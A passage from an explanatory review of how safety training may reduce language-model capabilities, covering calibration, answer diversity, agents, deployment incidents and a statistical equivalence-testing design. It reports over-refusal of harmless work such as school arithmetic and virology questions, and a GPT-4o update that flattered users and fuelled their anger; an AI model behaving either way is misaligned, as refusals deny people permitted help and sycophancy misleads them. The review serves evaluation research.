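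*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes a tighter comparison by training Qwen3-4B on the same ordinary questions with different methods. DPO and reinforcement learning worsened the model's calibration, but supervised fine-tuning did not. The questions had nothing to do with safety, so preference training can evidently harm calibration whatever it teaches. Safety training that uses preferences probably harms calibration too, while simple refusal fine-tuning may not.

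The damage to calibration is fairly easy to repair. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied four preference-trained models with calibration errors of 14 to 20 points. Further fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions cut the errors to between 2 and 7 points and slightly raised accuracy. For one model, rescaling the probabilities alone reduced the error from 19.5 to 11.3 points without changing any answers. The models had apparently kept much of the information about which answers were doubtful.

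Ordinary scoring can also penalize an improvement. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Kalai and colleagues' observation that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If safety training taught a model to admit ignorance instead of guessing, its accuracy score would fall, even though many users would prefer the new behavior.

### Variety of answers

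Researchers measure variety by asking a model the same thing many times and comparing the answers, for instance by counting different word sequences or comparing meanings. Kirk and colleagues did this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) and found that RLHF models gave much less varied answers than models with only supervised fine-tuning, though the RLHF models coped better with unfamiliar inputs.

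Xiao and colleagues describe a likely mechanism, called preference collapse. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, a model that reflected those preferences would give the first answer 60% of the time. Preference training tends to push that figure well above 60%, so the minority answer nearly disappears. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) reports behavior consistent with this, such as post-trained models favoring 7 when asked for a random number.

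Most benchmarks use one answer per question, so they can't detect whether a model's answers have become less varied. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while another always gives the same answer to a problem and is right on 20% of them. Both would score about 20% on a benchmark. But if a programmer ran each model ten times per problem and kept any solution that passed the tests, the first would solve about 89% of the problems and the second would still solve 20%.

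Less variety can also make errors harder to spot, because people sometimes check an answer by asking again to see whether it changes. When Huang, Li and colleagues repeated the questions that post-trained models had got wrong with high confidence, the models kept giving the same false answer in 68% of cases. Some of this repetition is to be expected, because the researchers chose only confident errors.

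These studies concern post-training or preference training in general, so they don't show that the safety content reduces variety. Kirk and colleagues, for example, trained models to summarize text and follow instructions. Less variety may also help when a question has a single correct answer.

### Long documents, long conversations and agents

Researchers can test memory for long documents by placing facts at different points in a long text and asking questions that require one or more of them. Safety training could weaken this ability because its examples are often too short to exercise it. The main results of the experiments by Huang, Hu and colleagues; Xie and colleagues; and Sun and colleagues include no long-document test, and Han and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in theirs. The good mathematics scores in these experiments do not show whether a model can still recall facts from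 a 200-page contract.

Long conversations have also had little attention. Even MT-Bench, which is designed to test multi-turn conversation, stops after two requests. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to test longer ones, because it found that models' performance fell by an average of 39% when users revealed a task's requirements over several messages instead of all at once. The study did not compare models before and after safety training, so the drop may have nothing to do with safety training.

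Agents use tools to carry out tasks with many steps, and researchers measure the share of whole tasks they complete. A small rise in over-refusal could matter much more for agents than in a chat. If a model refuses 1% of harmless steps at random, it has about a 40% chance of refusing at least once in a 50-step task. Some agents would recover by trying again, while others would leave the work half finished. At the same rate, a test of 250 separate harmless prompts would show only two or three refusals, which researchers could easily dismiss.

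*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that defenses against jailbreaks can make agents refuse harmless requests and become less useful. But the defenses it tested operate while the model runs and do not change its weights. Measuring the effect of safety training would require running the same agent tasks, with the same tools, on the model before and after the training.

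### Languages other than English

A model trained on English refusals could lose ability in another language without any change in its English scores. The simplest test is to ask the model the same questions in several languages before and after training and compare the changes. *ACTR* did this for five languages, although problems with answer formats made some of its scores hard to interpret.

Zahraei and colleagues found that models' answers matched the surveys less closely, by 0.050 on the same 0-to-1 scale, when the questions were in Arabic, Persian or Turkish instead of English. Nearly all of the 26 models did worse, including several built for Arabic. But a model can do worse in Persian because it saw less Persian during pretraining, and Zahraei and colleagues say they can't separate this effect from weaker cultural understanding. The comparison between languages also can't show whether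 safety training widened the gap, because that would require measuring the gap before and after the training.

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) compares models before and after safety training in Arabic and tracks refusals of harmless and harmful prompts. Those measurements can reveal over-refusal, but it would take a separate test to show whether the models still wrote and reasoned as well in Arabic as before.

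### Intended refusals and lost skills

Developers want some of these changes, and it would be unfair to count those as damage. Safety training is meant to make a model refuse to help someone make a pathogen. A developer may even accept that the model will turn away some honest virologists, because it can't check who is asking. Some of the refusals that Zahraei and colleagues counted could also be intended, since a company might not want its model to imagine being a citizen of some country and give an opinion on domestic violence.

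This defense works only if the developer says in advance what the model should refuse. Otherwise, the developer could call almost any refusal intentional afterward. No sensible policy would require a model to refuse school arithmetic, so the refusals of GSM8K problems were a failure of the training. Overconfidence is hard to defend as intentional.

Knowing whether a refusal was intended also doesn't tell a researcher whether the model still has the skill. To test that, the researcher can look at the probabilities of the possible answers, as Zahraei and colleagues did, or suppress the refusal and check what the model writes. If either method recovers correct answers, the model refuses more often but is no less capable. If the model still gets harmless virology questions wrong, as the models did after RMU, the refusal policy can't explain the loss.

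## Evidence from deployed systems

Leading AI developers test new models on far more than the handful of benchmarks in a typical safety paper, and they have experts and some users try new versions before release. If this testing reliably caught regressions, a developer's assurance that safety training had left capabilities intact would be good evidence, even without published scores. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 give reason to doubt that it does. Safety training caused none of them, so they are evidence about how sensitive the tests are, not about how safety training affects capabilities.

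### GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had gone through. Results from automated tests of mathematics, programming, chat quality and personality generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version in a live trial and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems.

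The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A developer who tests each part of a safety method separately could likewise miss a problem caused by combining them.

This is the only one of the three incidents in which training changed the model's weights. But OpenAI reports no loss of mathematical or programming skill, so the automated tests may have accurately measured the abilities they covered. The live trial is more worrying because people, like AI judges, can prefer pleasing answers, and a larger trial might have shown an even clearer preference for the update.

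OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as hallucination or personality even when the metrics look good, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes run an early trial for users who volunteer direct feedback.

### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs, August and September 2025

The next incident involved the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models, not the models themselves. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that the first bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with a greater impact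 in the last week. Another bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5.

Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a faulty step may not make the final answer wrong. Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

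Averaging probably made the bugs harder to see as well. Suppose a bug affects 2% of requests and cuts accuracy on those from 80% to 40%. The people affected would be right to complain, but average accuracy would fall by only 0.8 points. Safety training should be easier to test in this respect because it changes the model for everyone. A researcher who asks about the damaged skill will see the problem repeatedly, whereas these bugs appeared only intermittently.

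Anthropic fixed the bugs, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company was changing its internal processes to prevent similar disruptions. The changes included evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and continuous quality tests on the systems that serve users.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

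Half a year later, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began complaining that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product, none of which altered a model's weights.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Its tests had shown what it describes as "slightly lower intelligence" on most tasks, but it judged the faster responses to be worth the loss. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The tests had worked, but Anthropic misjudged how large a loss users would accept.

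On March 26, to reduce computing costs, Anthropic began deleting the model's old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The deletion should have happened once, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and employees' own use of the tool. A benchmark that ran each task without a long pause would not have triggered it.

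The third change is the most relevant to preservation claims because it caused a small loss that several weeks of internal testing had not detected. On April 16, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 words in its final answers, unless a task needed more. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

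Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, say how many tasks it had, or give error bars. Someone who tries many lines on many tests will find some drops by chance, but a drop on both models makes chance a less likely explanation. The loss was small, which helps explain why the first round of tests missed it. If the instruction changed 12% of results, either from right to wrong or from wrong to right, a researcher running each task once would need about 1,040 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point loss. Many tests of programming agents have 60 to 300 tasks, though developers partly compensate by running each task several times.

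The instruction may have done harm by discouraging the model from reasoning in writing. Training on short refusals might do the same. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It will also give changes that might reduce intelligence a longer trial period and a gradual release. More employees will use the exact public version, because internal test versions had helped hide the deletion bug.

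These incidents show that losses can get past much more testing than most safety papers report, especially when nobody has thought to test the affected behavior, when only some requests are affected, or when the loss is a few points. They can't show how often large test suites fail, because the public mostly hears about the misses. A developer that catches a regression before release has little reason to announce it.

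### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Models that Anthropic releases in two versions provide a different kind of evidence. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for approved organizations, and its more permissive safeguards are the only difference, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

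The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, requests in its apps that set off a classifier went to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic published scores for both versions on several tests of the two earlier releases in its *System Card* (2026) for version 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1. A system card is the long report on testing that a developer publishes with a model. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench mostly test programming and technical work, while OSWorld tests the use of a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard.

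| Version | Test | Mythos (%) | Fable (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95 | 0.5 |
| 5 | SWE-bench Pro | 80.3 | 80 | 0.3 |
| 5 | OSWorld-Verified | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 |
| 5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 5.1 |

The safeguards lowered scores on the first three tests by almost nothing. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% overall, 5.3 points below Mythos 5, so switching in a random fifth of attempts should have lowered the score by about 1.1 points. The other 2.6 points of the drop could be chance. The classifiers may also have been triggered more often by tasks on which Opus 4.8 was particularly weak, or switching models mid-task may have hurt performance.

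The largest gap is 5.1 points. Anthropic ran each of the 66 tasks 10 times with Mythos 5.1 and 15 times with Fable 5.1, and treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval from 0.3 to 9.9 points. With only 66 tasks, the gap on other technical work is even less certain. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) argues that the safeguards caused the gap by lowering scores on work unrelated to cybersecurity, such as physics simulation and formal proofs. That fits the general description of the test, but Anthropic's explanation, which paddo quotes, doesn't identify the tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards", so the released version of Fable 5.1 may lose fewer points.

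Average users should notice a much smaller effect than these benchmarks suggest, because more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions at launch involved no handover to another model. The handovers mainly affected people in certain professions. Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist might rarely have got an answer from the stronger model.

None of these gaps measures how much ability safety training removed. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so they had the same safety training, and any ability it removed is missing from both. Suppose it had lowered the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 10 points. Mythos 5.1 would have scored 70.9% without it instead of 60.9%, but the measured gap between Mythos and Fable would still be 5.1 points. For the same reason, the tie on OSWorld-Verified doesn't show that safety training left capabilities intact.

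Mythos 5.1 is a safety-trained model with fewer filters around it, though Anthropic's wording can obscure this. In one passage of the 5.1 card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" and reflecting the model's underlying capabilities. But elsewhere it reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious programming requests about as often as other recent Claude models did.

Unlike the classifiers, one early safeguard for Fable 5 modified the model's capabilities while it was running, to stop people using it to build competing AI systems. Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic mentions these failures in a chapter on the model's welfare, where it reports that the launched version of the safeguard did not increase the model's apparent distress. That finding does not measure the effect on reasoning. Anthropic soon replaced the safeguard with a handover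 to an Opus model. The prototypes show that an intervention can damage reasoning without any training, but they are no better than the classifiers as evidence of how safety training affects capabilities.

### What system cards disclose

Anthropic's cards are informative. The 5.1 card often gives the number of attempts per task and the model version tested. It also reports some regressions. For example, Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% on the main part of FrontierCode, a programming test, compared with 53.5% for Fable 5, because it made more unrequested changes.

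But these comparisons are with earlier models, and a new model differs from its predecessor in much more than safety training. Fable 5.1 scored almost 14 points higher than Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If safety training had reduced that gain by 3 points, nobody could tell from the two scores.

Changes in the safeguards can confuse the comparison further. On Toolathlon, a test of using software tools, Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% with its classifiers on, while Mythos 5 scored 79.3% with them off. The classifiers ended four of Fable 5.1's 324 attempts, which Anthropic counted as failures. Had all four succeeded, the score would have been 79.0%, so the classifiers alone could explain most of the apparent decline. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz complained about an earlier case of this problem and asked for both versions' scores on every test, along with how often the safeguards stepped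 in. The summary table in the version 5 card gives both scores in only four of its 26 rows.

The more important omission is a comparison of capabilities before and after safety training. Anthropic ran all the evaluations in the 5.1 card's capabilities chapter on the final model. But it also has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which it uses to measure some dangerous capabilities, and it sometimes gives outside evaluators models with and without harmlessness training. Testing both versions on ordinary mathematics, programming and long-document tasks would largely show whether safety training left capabilities intact, if the two versions' training was otherwise similar. Publishing those scores probably wouldn't help anyone cause harm.

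In 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic published benchmark scores from before and after preference training, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration before and after post-training. Smaller updates can receive much less documentation than new models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it describes its safety testing in system cards for big launches, but it had not proactively announced the sycophantic GPT-4o update. It conceded that its release notes said too little about the changes and promised to list known limitations with later updates.

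### User complaints as evidence

Users try models on a far wider range of work than any benchmark covers, and they helped uncover both of Anthropic's incidents. The company credited detailed user reports with helping it find the 2025 bugs, and in 2026 it singled out people who had posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. Such examples are much better evidence than a general impression that a model has become worse, because someone else can run the same request on both versions.

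Complaints are also noisy, and in both incidents Anthropic at first had trouble telling them apart from normal variation. The three Claude Code changes affected different people at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. People are more likely to post when their program suddenly stops working than when it works as usual, and those who have read that a model got worse may start blaming it for ordinary mistakes. A count of complaints therefore can't show whether there was a loss or how large it was.

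Users may correctly notice that a service has changed but be wrong about the cause. paddo recounts that when Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after a suspension, many users were convinced that Anthropic had made the model dumber. An outside benchmark then found that the weights were the same and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, so the difference users noticed was not evidence of damage to the model.

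Some capability losses are unlikely to produce complaints. A user who trusts a confident wrong answer has no reason to report it, and the users in OpenAI's live trial seemed to like a version that the company soon had to withdraw. Most importantly, when a developer finishes safety training before releasing a new model, users have never tried the baseline model, so they can't notice what the training removed.

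## What a credible check requires

Developers usually have the baseline model and can run any test on it, so they could properly check a claim that capabilities were preserved. No safety paper described so far follows the whole procedure, but researchers have tried almost every part of it, often in work on compression.

### Margins and settings fixed in advance

The developer should first declare a margin for each ability, meaning the largest drop it would accept, so that nobody can dismiss a drop as marginal after seeing it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how running models as agents affects their safety scores, used a margin of 2 points because its researchers thought this was the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Margins can differ between abilities. A company building a medical assistant might accept a loss of 5 points in competition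 mathematics but only 1 point in medicine.

A margin chosen after seeing the results supports a weaker claim. *PRISM* (2026) added a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after the main results were known, and properly labeled that analysis exploratory. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each result would satisfy and calls these figures "exclusion bounds". They rule out larger effects but don't show that any remaining effect is small enough to ignore.

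The developer should also decide in advance how to choose the training settings and which saved version of the model to test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* makes this argument about the reverse problem, in which someone fine-tunes a safe model for a task like mathematics and wants to know whether it is still safe. The papers behind two popular methods for preserving safety used different training settings, harmful questions and judges, so their results are hard to compare. The paper proposes choosing the settings by accuracy on a task with verifiable answers, as someone who wanted to use the model would.

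The paper's results show how much this choice matters. Llama-8B scored 68.5% on GSM8K after ordinary fine-tuning. With SafeLoRA, one of the two methods, the safest version of the model scored 49.7% and the most accurate one 67.8%, although they gave similar shares of harmful answers (2.5% and 3.2%). SafeLoRA therefore lowered accuracy by either 19 points or less than one, depending on how the researcher picked the version. For refusal training, a reasonable rule might be to test the first saved version that refuses 95% of a separate set of harmful requests. If the rule also uses a capability score, the final test needs different questions from the ones used for that score.

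### Baseline, control and repeated training

The main comparison is with the baseline model, not with a raw pretrained model or rival safety methods.

The developer also needs a matched control model to separate the effect of the safety content from that of further training. For refusal training, the developer could train the control on the same number of harmless requests, paired with ordinary answers as short as the refusals, using the same learning rate and number of steps.

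*One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) used this kind of control to study whether a defense against one risk makes another worse. In four cases where it did, the researchers also trained the same base model on a matched amount of GSM8K data. In two cases, this control training reduced the other risk, so extra training alone could not explain the increase. In the other two, it increased the risk by 10.1% and 19.9%, compared with 35.7% and 56.3% for the defenses, so ordinary fine-tuning might account for about a third of the effect. In a capability check, GSM8K would be a poor choice of training data for the control, because practice on its arithmetic problems could improve the control's math.

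Safety methods that remove weights instead of training them need a different control. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compared removing the weights most responsible for harmful text with removing random weights, matched in number and size. The random removal had almost no effect on harmfulness or capability.

Repeating the training with different random seeds guards against a lucky or unlucky run. Two teams that trained s1.1-32B on the same refusals got MATH500 scores 26 points apart. A developer can test a single model to support a claim about that model, but a claim about the training method requires several training runs.

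The developer should also report how much safety each copy gained. But two models can perform the target behavior equally well and still differ in capability. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined models that researchers had trained to behave oddly. Two of them showed the intended behavior 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary chat requests normally while the other repeated itself.

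### Choosing the tests

The baseline score on each test needs to be high enough for a drop to show, but the questions shouldn't be so easy that a model could lose much of its skill and still answer them. A baseline between about 40% and 80%, and well above guessing, is a sensible target. The tests should cover abilities close to the safety data, such as harmless biology and computer security, as well as distant ones, such as mathematics and programming.

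Refusals should be counted separately from wrong answers. Suppose that of 1,125 harmless biology questions, 40 go from right to refused, 15 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. The score falls by 35 questions, or 3.1 points, but without the 40 refusals it would have risen by five questions. Someone using the model would still not get those 40 answers, so the developer should report the change both with and without refusals.

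Safety tests can also give misleading results on damaged models. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes models that replied to harmful requests with a single letter after being fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. An automatic judge classed many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A different judge might class them as safe, so the developer should read some replies before drawing conclusions about safety or capability.

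### Prompts, scoring and records

Both models must get exactly the same prompts. *Brittlebench* (2026) notes that a typo, a reformatted list of options or an extra space can move a model's score by several points. Prompts can also change unintentionally. When Singh turned on the chat format in a widely used testing program, the program automatically split the worked examples into separate conversation turns. On an unchanged model, that lowered the GSM8K score by 6 points and flipped 24% of the grades. The safest approach is to save every prompt and have a program confirm that the two sets match.

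The models should also be run on the same software. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested a compressed version of Llama-3.3-70B that scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The drop was much smaller when they ran the compressed model in different software, so a bug had probably caused most of it.

Scoring can produce an equally large false result. The jump in Singh's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6% came from switching between two scoring rules built into the testing program. The strict rule required a number right after four hash signs, so it rejected answers like "#### $18" because of the dollar sign. It rejected 617 of the 1,000 answers, and a more flexible program scored 336 of those as correct.

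Safety training can change how a model writes its answers, so grading both models by the same rule can still mislead. If the baseline wrote "18" and the trained model wrote "$18", a rule that accepted only "18" would make arithmetic ability appear to collapse. Yuan (2026) describes an example in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, where a model was trained to extract details from financial filings. Partway through training, one copy appeared to be 55.0% accurate. Most of its "errors" were differences such as "Item 1" instead of "1", and accepting both raised the score to 98.1%. Yuan settled on the more flexible rule before the final experiment. A developer should do the same and read a sample of the answers whose grades changed.

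Finally, the developer should publish the result for every question, with a label that links the two models' answers. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results for 5,000 problems in each condition but had not linked them, so it could not run a paired test and called its evidence of equivalence only suggestive. Singh recommends publishing the per-question results alongside a declared margin, the paired test, the flip rate, and the number of questions used compared with the number needed.

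### Testing the suite on a damaged model

A suite that reports no loss is more convincing if it has already detected a similar loss. The developer can damage a copy of the baseline model by a known amount and check that the suite detects the damage. The suite should also report no loss when the developer reruns it on the unchanged baseline.

Kübler and colleagues did something close to this for compression. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 25,000 questions, then reran the unchanged model, sometimes with different hardware or software. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the grades flipped, and their statistical test correctly found no evidence of a loss. The test did flag a compressed version that scored 1.73 points lower and a pruned version of a related model that scored 2.59 points lower. But those losses were measured on the same questions, so the experiment had no independent measure of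 the damage.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) damaged five small models in graded steps. Their benchmark, TinyChange, makes 58 altered copies of a model by fine-tuning it briefly, removing some of its weights or adding random noise to them. A test with 100 algebra questions from MMLU, each answered ten times, reliably detected pruning only when about a sixteenth of the weights had been removed. Comparing the probabilities of a single output token detected the removal of one weight in a thousand. Both methods respond to any change, including an improvement, so they don't directly measure sensitivity to a loss of capability. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) extended the pruning to as little as one weight in a million.

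Removing weights does not always do damage, as the experiment with random removal showed, so the developer needs a separate, larger test to measure how much ability the altered copy has lost. It also helps to choose damage like the kind safety training might cause. One copy could be trained on more and more of the short refusals in DirectRefusal, which are known to harm reasoning, until it has lost slightly more ability than the margin allows. Another could go through RMU, the unlearning method that damaged ability in biology and computer security. If the second copy passes the suite, the questions probably don't cover those subjects well enough.

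None of the safety papers described earlier reports a check like this for small losses, though their worst comparison methods show that the tests can detect a collapse. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) offers somewhat finer evidence from another field. With the same 635 test items and 5-point margin, its equivalence test passed one system built on a newer model but not another built on GPT-4.1, which would have needed a 12-point margin to pass.

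### A worked design

Yuan's study comes closest to the full procedure, although it concerns preference training on financial tasks rather than safety training. Yuan declared a 5-point margin, trained eight copies of a 4-billion-parameter model and tested each copy on three tasks, with 160 questions per task. The models passed on extracting details from filings, where they lost 0.55 points. They lost 3.52 points on writing commands for a search tool and narrowly missed passing, because the interval extended beyond the margin. They lost 30 points on sorting requests into categories. Yuan did not compare other training objectives, so the study can't show which part of the training caused the losses.

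Suppose a small team has given a 7-billion-parameter chat model refusal training on 2,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The team trains five copies with different random seeds, plus five matched controls on 2,000 harmless requests. It also runs the baseline twice to measure its noise. The flip rates and results in this example are invented.

To estimate flip rates, the team trains one more copy and gives it 400 questions from each test. It counts how many grades change but doesn't look at whether they improve or worsen, so that no one is tempted to adjust the margins after the pilot. If 48 of the 400 MMLU grades flip, the estimate is 12%. The true rate could plausibly be about 15%, so the team plans for 16%.

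The earlier formula gave a harmless method an 80% chance of passing one test. With five independent tests, its chance of passing all of them would be only 0.8⁵, or 33%. For an 80% chance overall, each test needs a chance of about 96%, which raises the number of questions by about four fifths:

n = (1.645 + 1.710)² × flip rate / m² ≈ 11.25 × flip rate / m²

Here m is the margin as a fraction, so 2 points is 0.02.

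| Test | Margin (points) | Planned flip rate | Questions needed | Where to find them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 2 | 16% | 4,500 | MMLU, with written answers |
| Mathematics | 3 | 18% | 2,250 | MATH, which has 5,000 competition problems |
| Harmless biology and computer security | 4 | 16% | 1,125 | 410 from MMLU, 715 new |
| Instruction-following | 4 | 16% | 1,125 | 541 from IFEval, 584 new |
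| Programming | 4 | 15% | 1,055 | HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems |

The 410 biology and security questions should not also appear in the general knowledge test. If the team can't find enough new questions, having the models answer each question several times helps. In an example by Miller, four answers per question halve the variance of a model's score, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it. Miller advises against making the model less random just to reduce noise, since that changes the behavior being tested.

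For each question, the team averages the grades of the five refusal-trained copies and subtracts the baseline's average grade. The mean of these differences is the change in the score. Its standard error combines the uncertainty from the choice of questions with the uncertainty from the training runs:

standard error = √(question error² + run error²)

The question error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n. The run error is the standard deviation of the five copies' scores divided by √5. A test passes if the change minus 1.645 standard errors is above −m. If most of the error comes from the five runs, the multiplier should rise toward 2.13, because five runs give only a rough estimate of their spread. Averaging over five copies removes some chance flips, so the planned question counts leave a little room for run error.

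The team can claim to have ruled out losses larger than the margins only if all five tests pass. This rule needs no correction for running several tests. If any true loss is at least as large as its margin, that test has at most about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all five pass is no higher.

A claim about individual tests gives the team five chances to be wrong. The team can correct for this by allowing a 1% error rate for each test, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.33. *PRISM* used the same correction for its five comparisons.

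Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to look for a real loss across several tests, even one smaller than the margins. Pooling all the questions works best when the damage is widespread, and looking at the most significant drop when it is limited to one test. Fisher's method, which combines the tests' separate p-values, is a compromise between the two.

### What the team may write

Suppose the five tests give these results, in points:

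| Test | Margin | Change | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 2 | −0.4 | −1.2 to +0.4 |
| Mathematics | 3 | −0.7 | −1.9 to +0.5 |
| Biology and security | 4 | −1.5 | −3.1 to +0.1 |
| Instruction-following | 4 | −1.7 | −3.3 to −0.1 |
| Programming | 4 | +0.6 | −1.1 to +2.3 |

Every test passes, so the team may write that refusal training lowered scores on these five tests by less than the declared margins, if it lowered them at all. It should add that instruction-following probably got slightly worse, since that whole interval is below zero. The results don't support the sentence "capabilities were unaffected". In a similar case, *Safety Under Scaffolding* found a difference that was statistically significant but within the 2-point margin.

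Suppose instruction-following falls by 3.1 points, with an interval from −4.7 to −1.5. This is inconclusive, because the true loss could be on either side of the 4-point margin. The other four tests still pass with the stricter multiplier, so the team may claim that any losses on those four are within their margins, but it must also report that instruction-following declined and that the loss may be larger than 4 points. Adding questions until the test passes would raise the chance of a false pass, so the team should either plan a second round in advance or start again with new questions.

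In a third case, the biology and security score falls by 9.0 points, with an interval from −10.6 to −7.4. The model fails this test, and the team must report a loss larger than its margin. Averaging the five changes would show a drop of only 2.2 points and hide the problem. If the model used to answer most of the lost questions correctly and now refuses them, the team may explain that it now refuses harmless biology questions. If the controls lost nearly as much, ordinary fine-tuning is the more likely cause, but the model is still worse than the baseline.

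The team could then try to repair the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend moving the weights partway back toward the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × baseline weights + q × trained weights

With q = 0.7, for instance, the model keeps 70% of the change that training made. The repaired model may be less safe, so the team has to repeat both the safety and capability tests. They have to use new questions, because otherwise every attempt would be another chance to pass by luck.

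### A scale of claims

A team can make a useful statement without running the whole design if it chooses a claim that fits its evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| No collapse | About 100 questions on each of several varied tests. With a 15% flip rate, this is usually enough to rule out a loss of 10 points. |
| No loss detected | A paired test, along with the smallest loss it would probably have detected. |
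| Any loss is below a bound calculated from the results | A paired interval for each named test, with a clear statement that nobody chose the bound in advance. |
| Any loss is less than 2 points on these tasks | A margin declared in advance, enough questions, and a pass on every test. |
| Equivalent within 2 points on these tasks | The same, plus evidence that any gain is also less than 2 points. On MMLU, this takes about 3,000 questions at the flip rate seen in compression. |
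| The method costs less than 2 points on these tasks | The same evidence as for a loss below 2 points, from several training runs and preferably several models. |
| The safety content costs less than 2 points | A comparison with matched controls that rules out a larger difference. |

No amount of testing would justify the claim that a model lost no ability at all.

### Cost, coverage and arbitrary margins

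The expense of this check may concern small teams. In the worked design, 12 runs of about 10,000 questions produce roughly 120,000 answers. Generating them takes under six hours on one GPU at 500 tokens per answer and 3,000 tokens per second. A reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens per answer would take more than two days at the same speed. Writing and checking about 1,300 new questions could easily cost more than the computing. Kübler and colleagues have released software for the statistics, as has Singh, so a team doesn't have to write its own.

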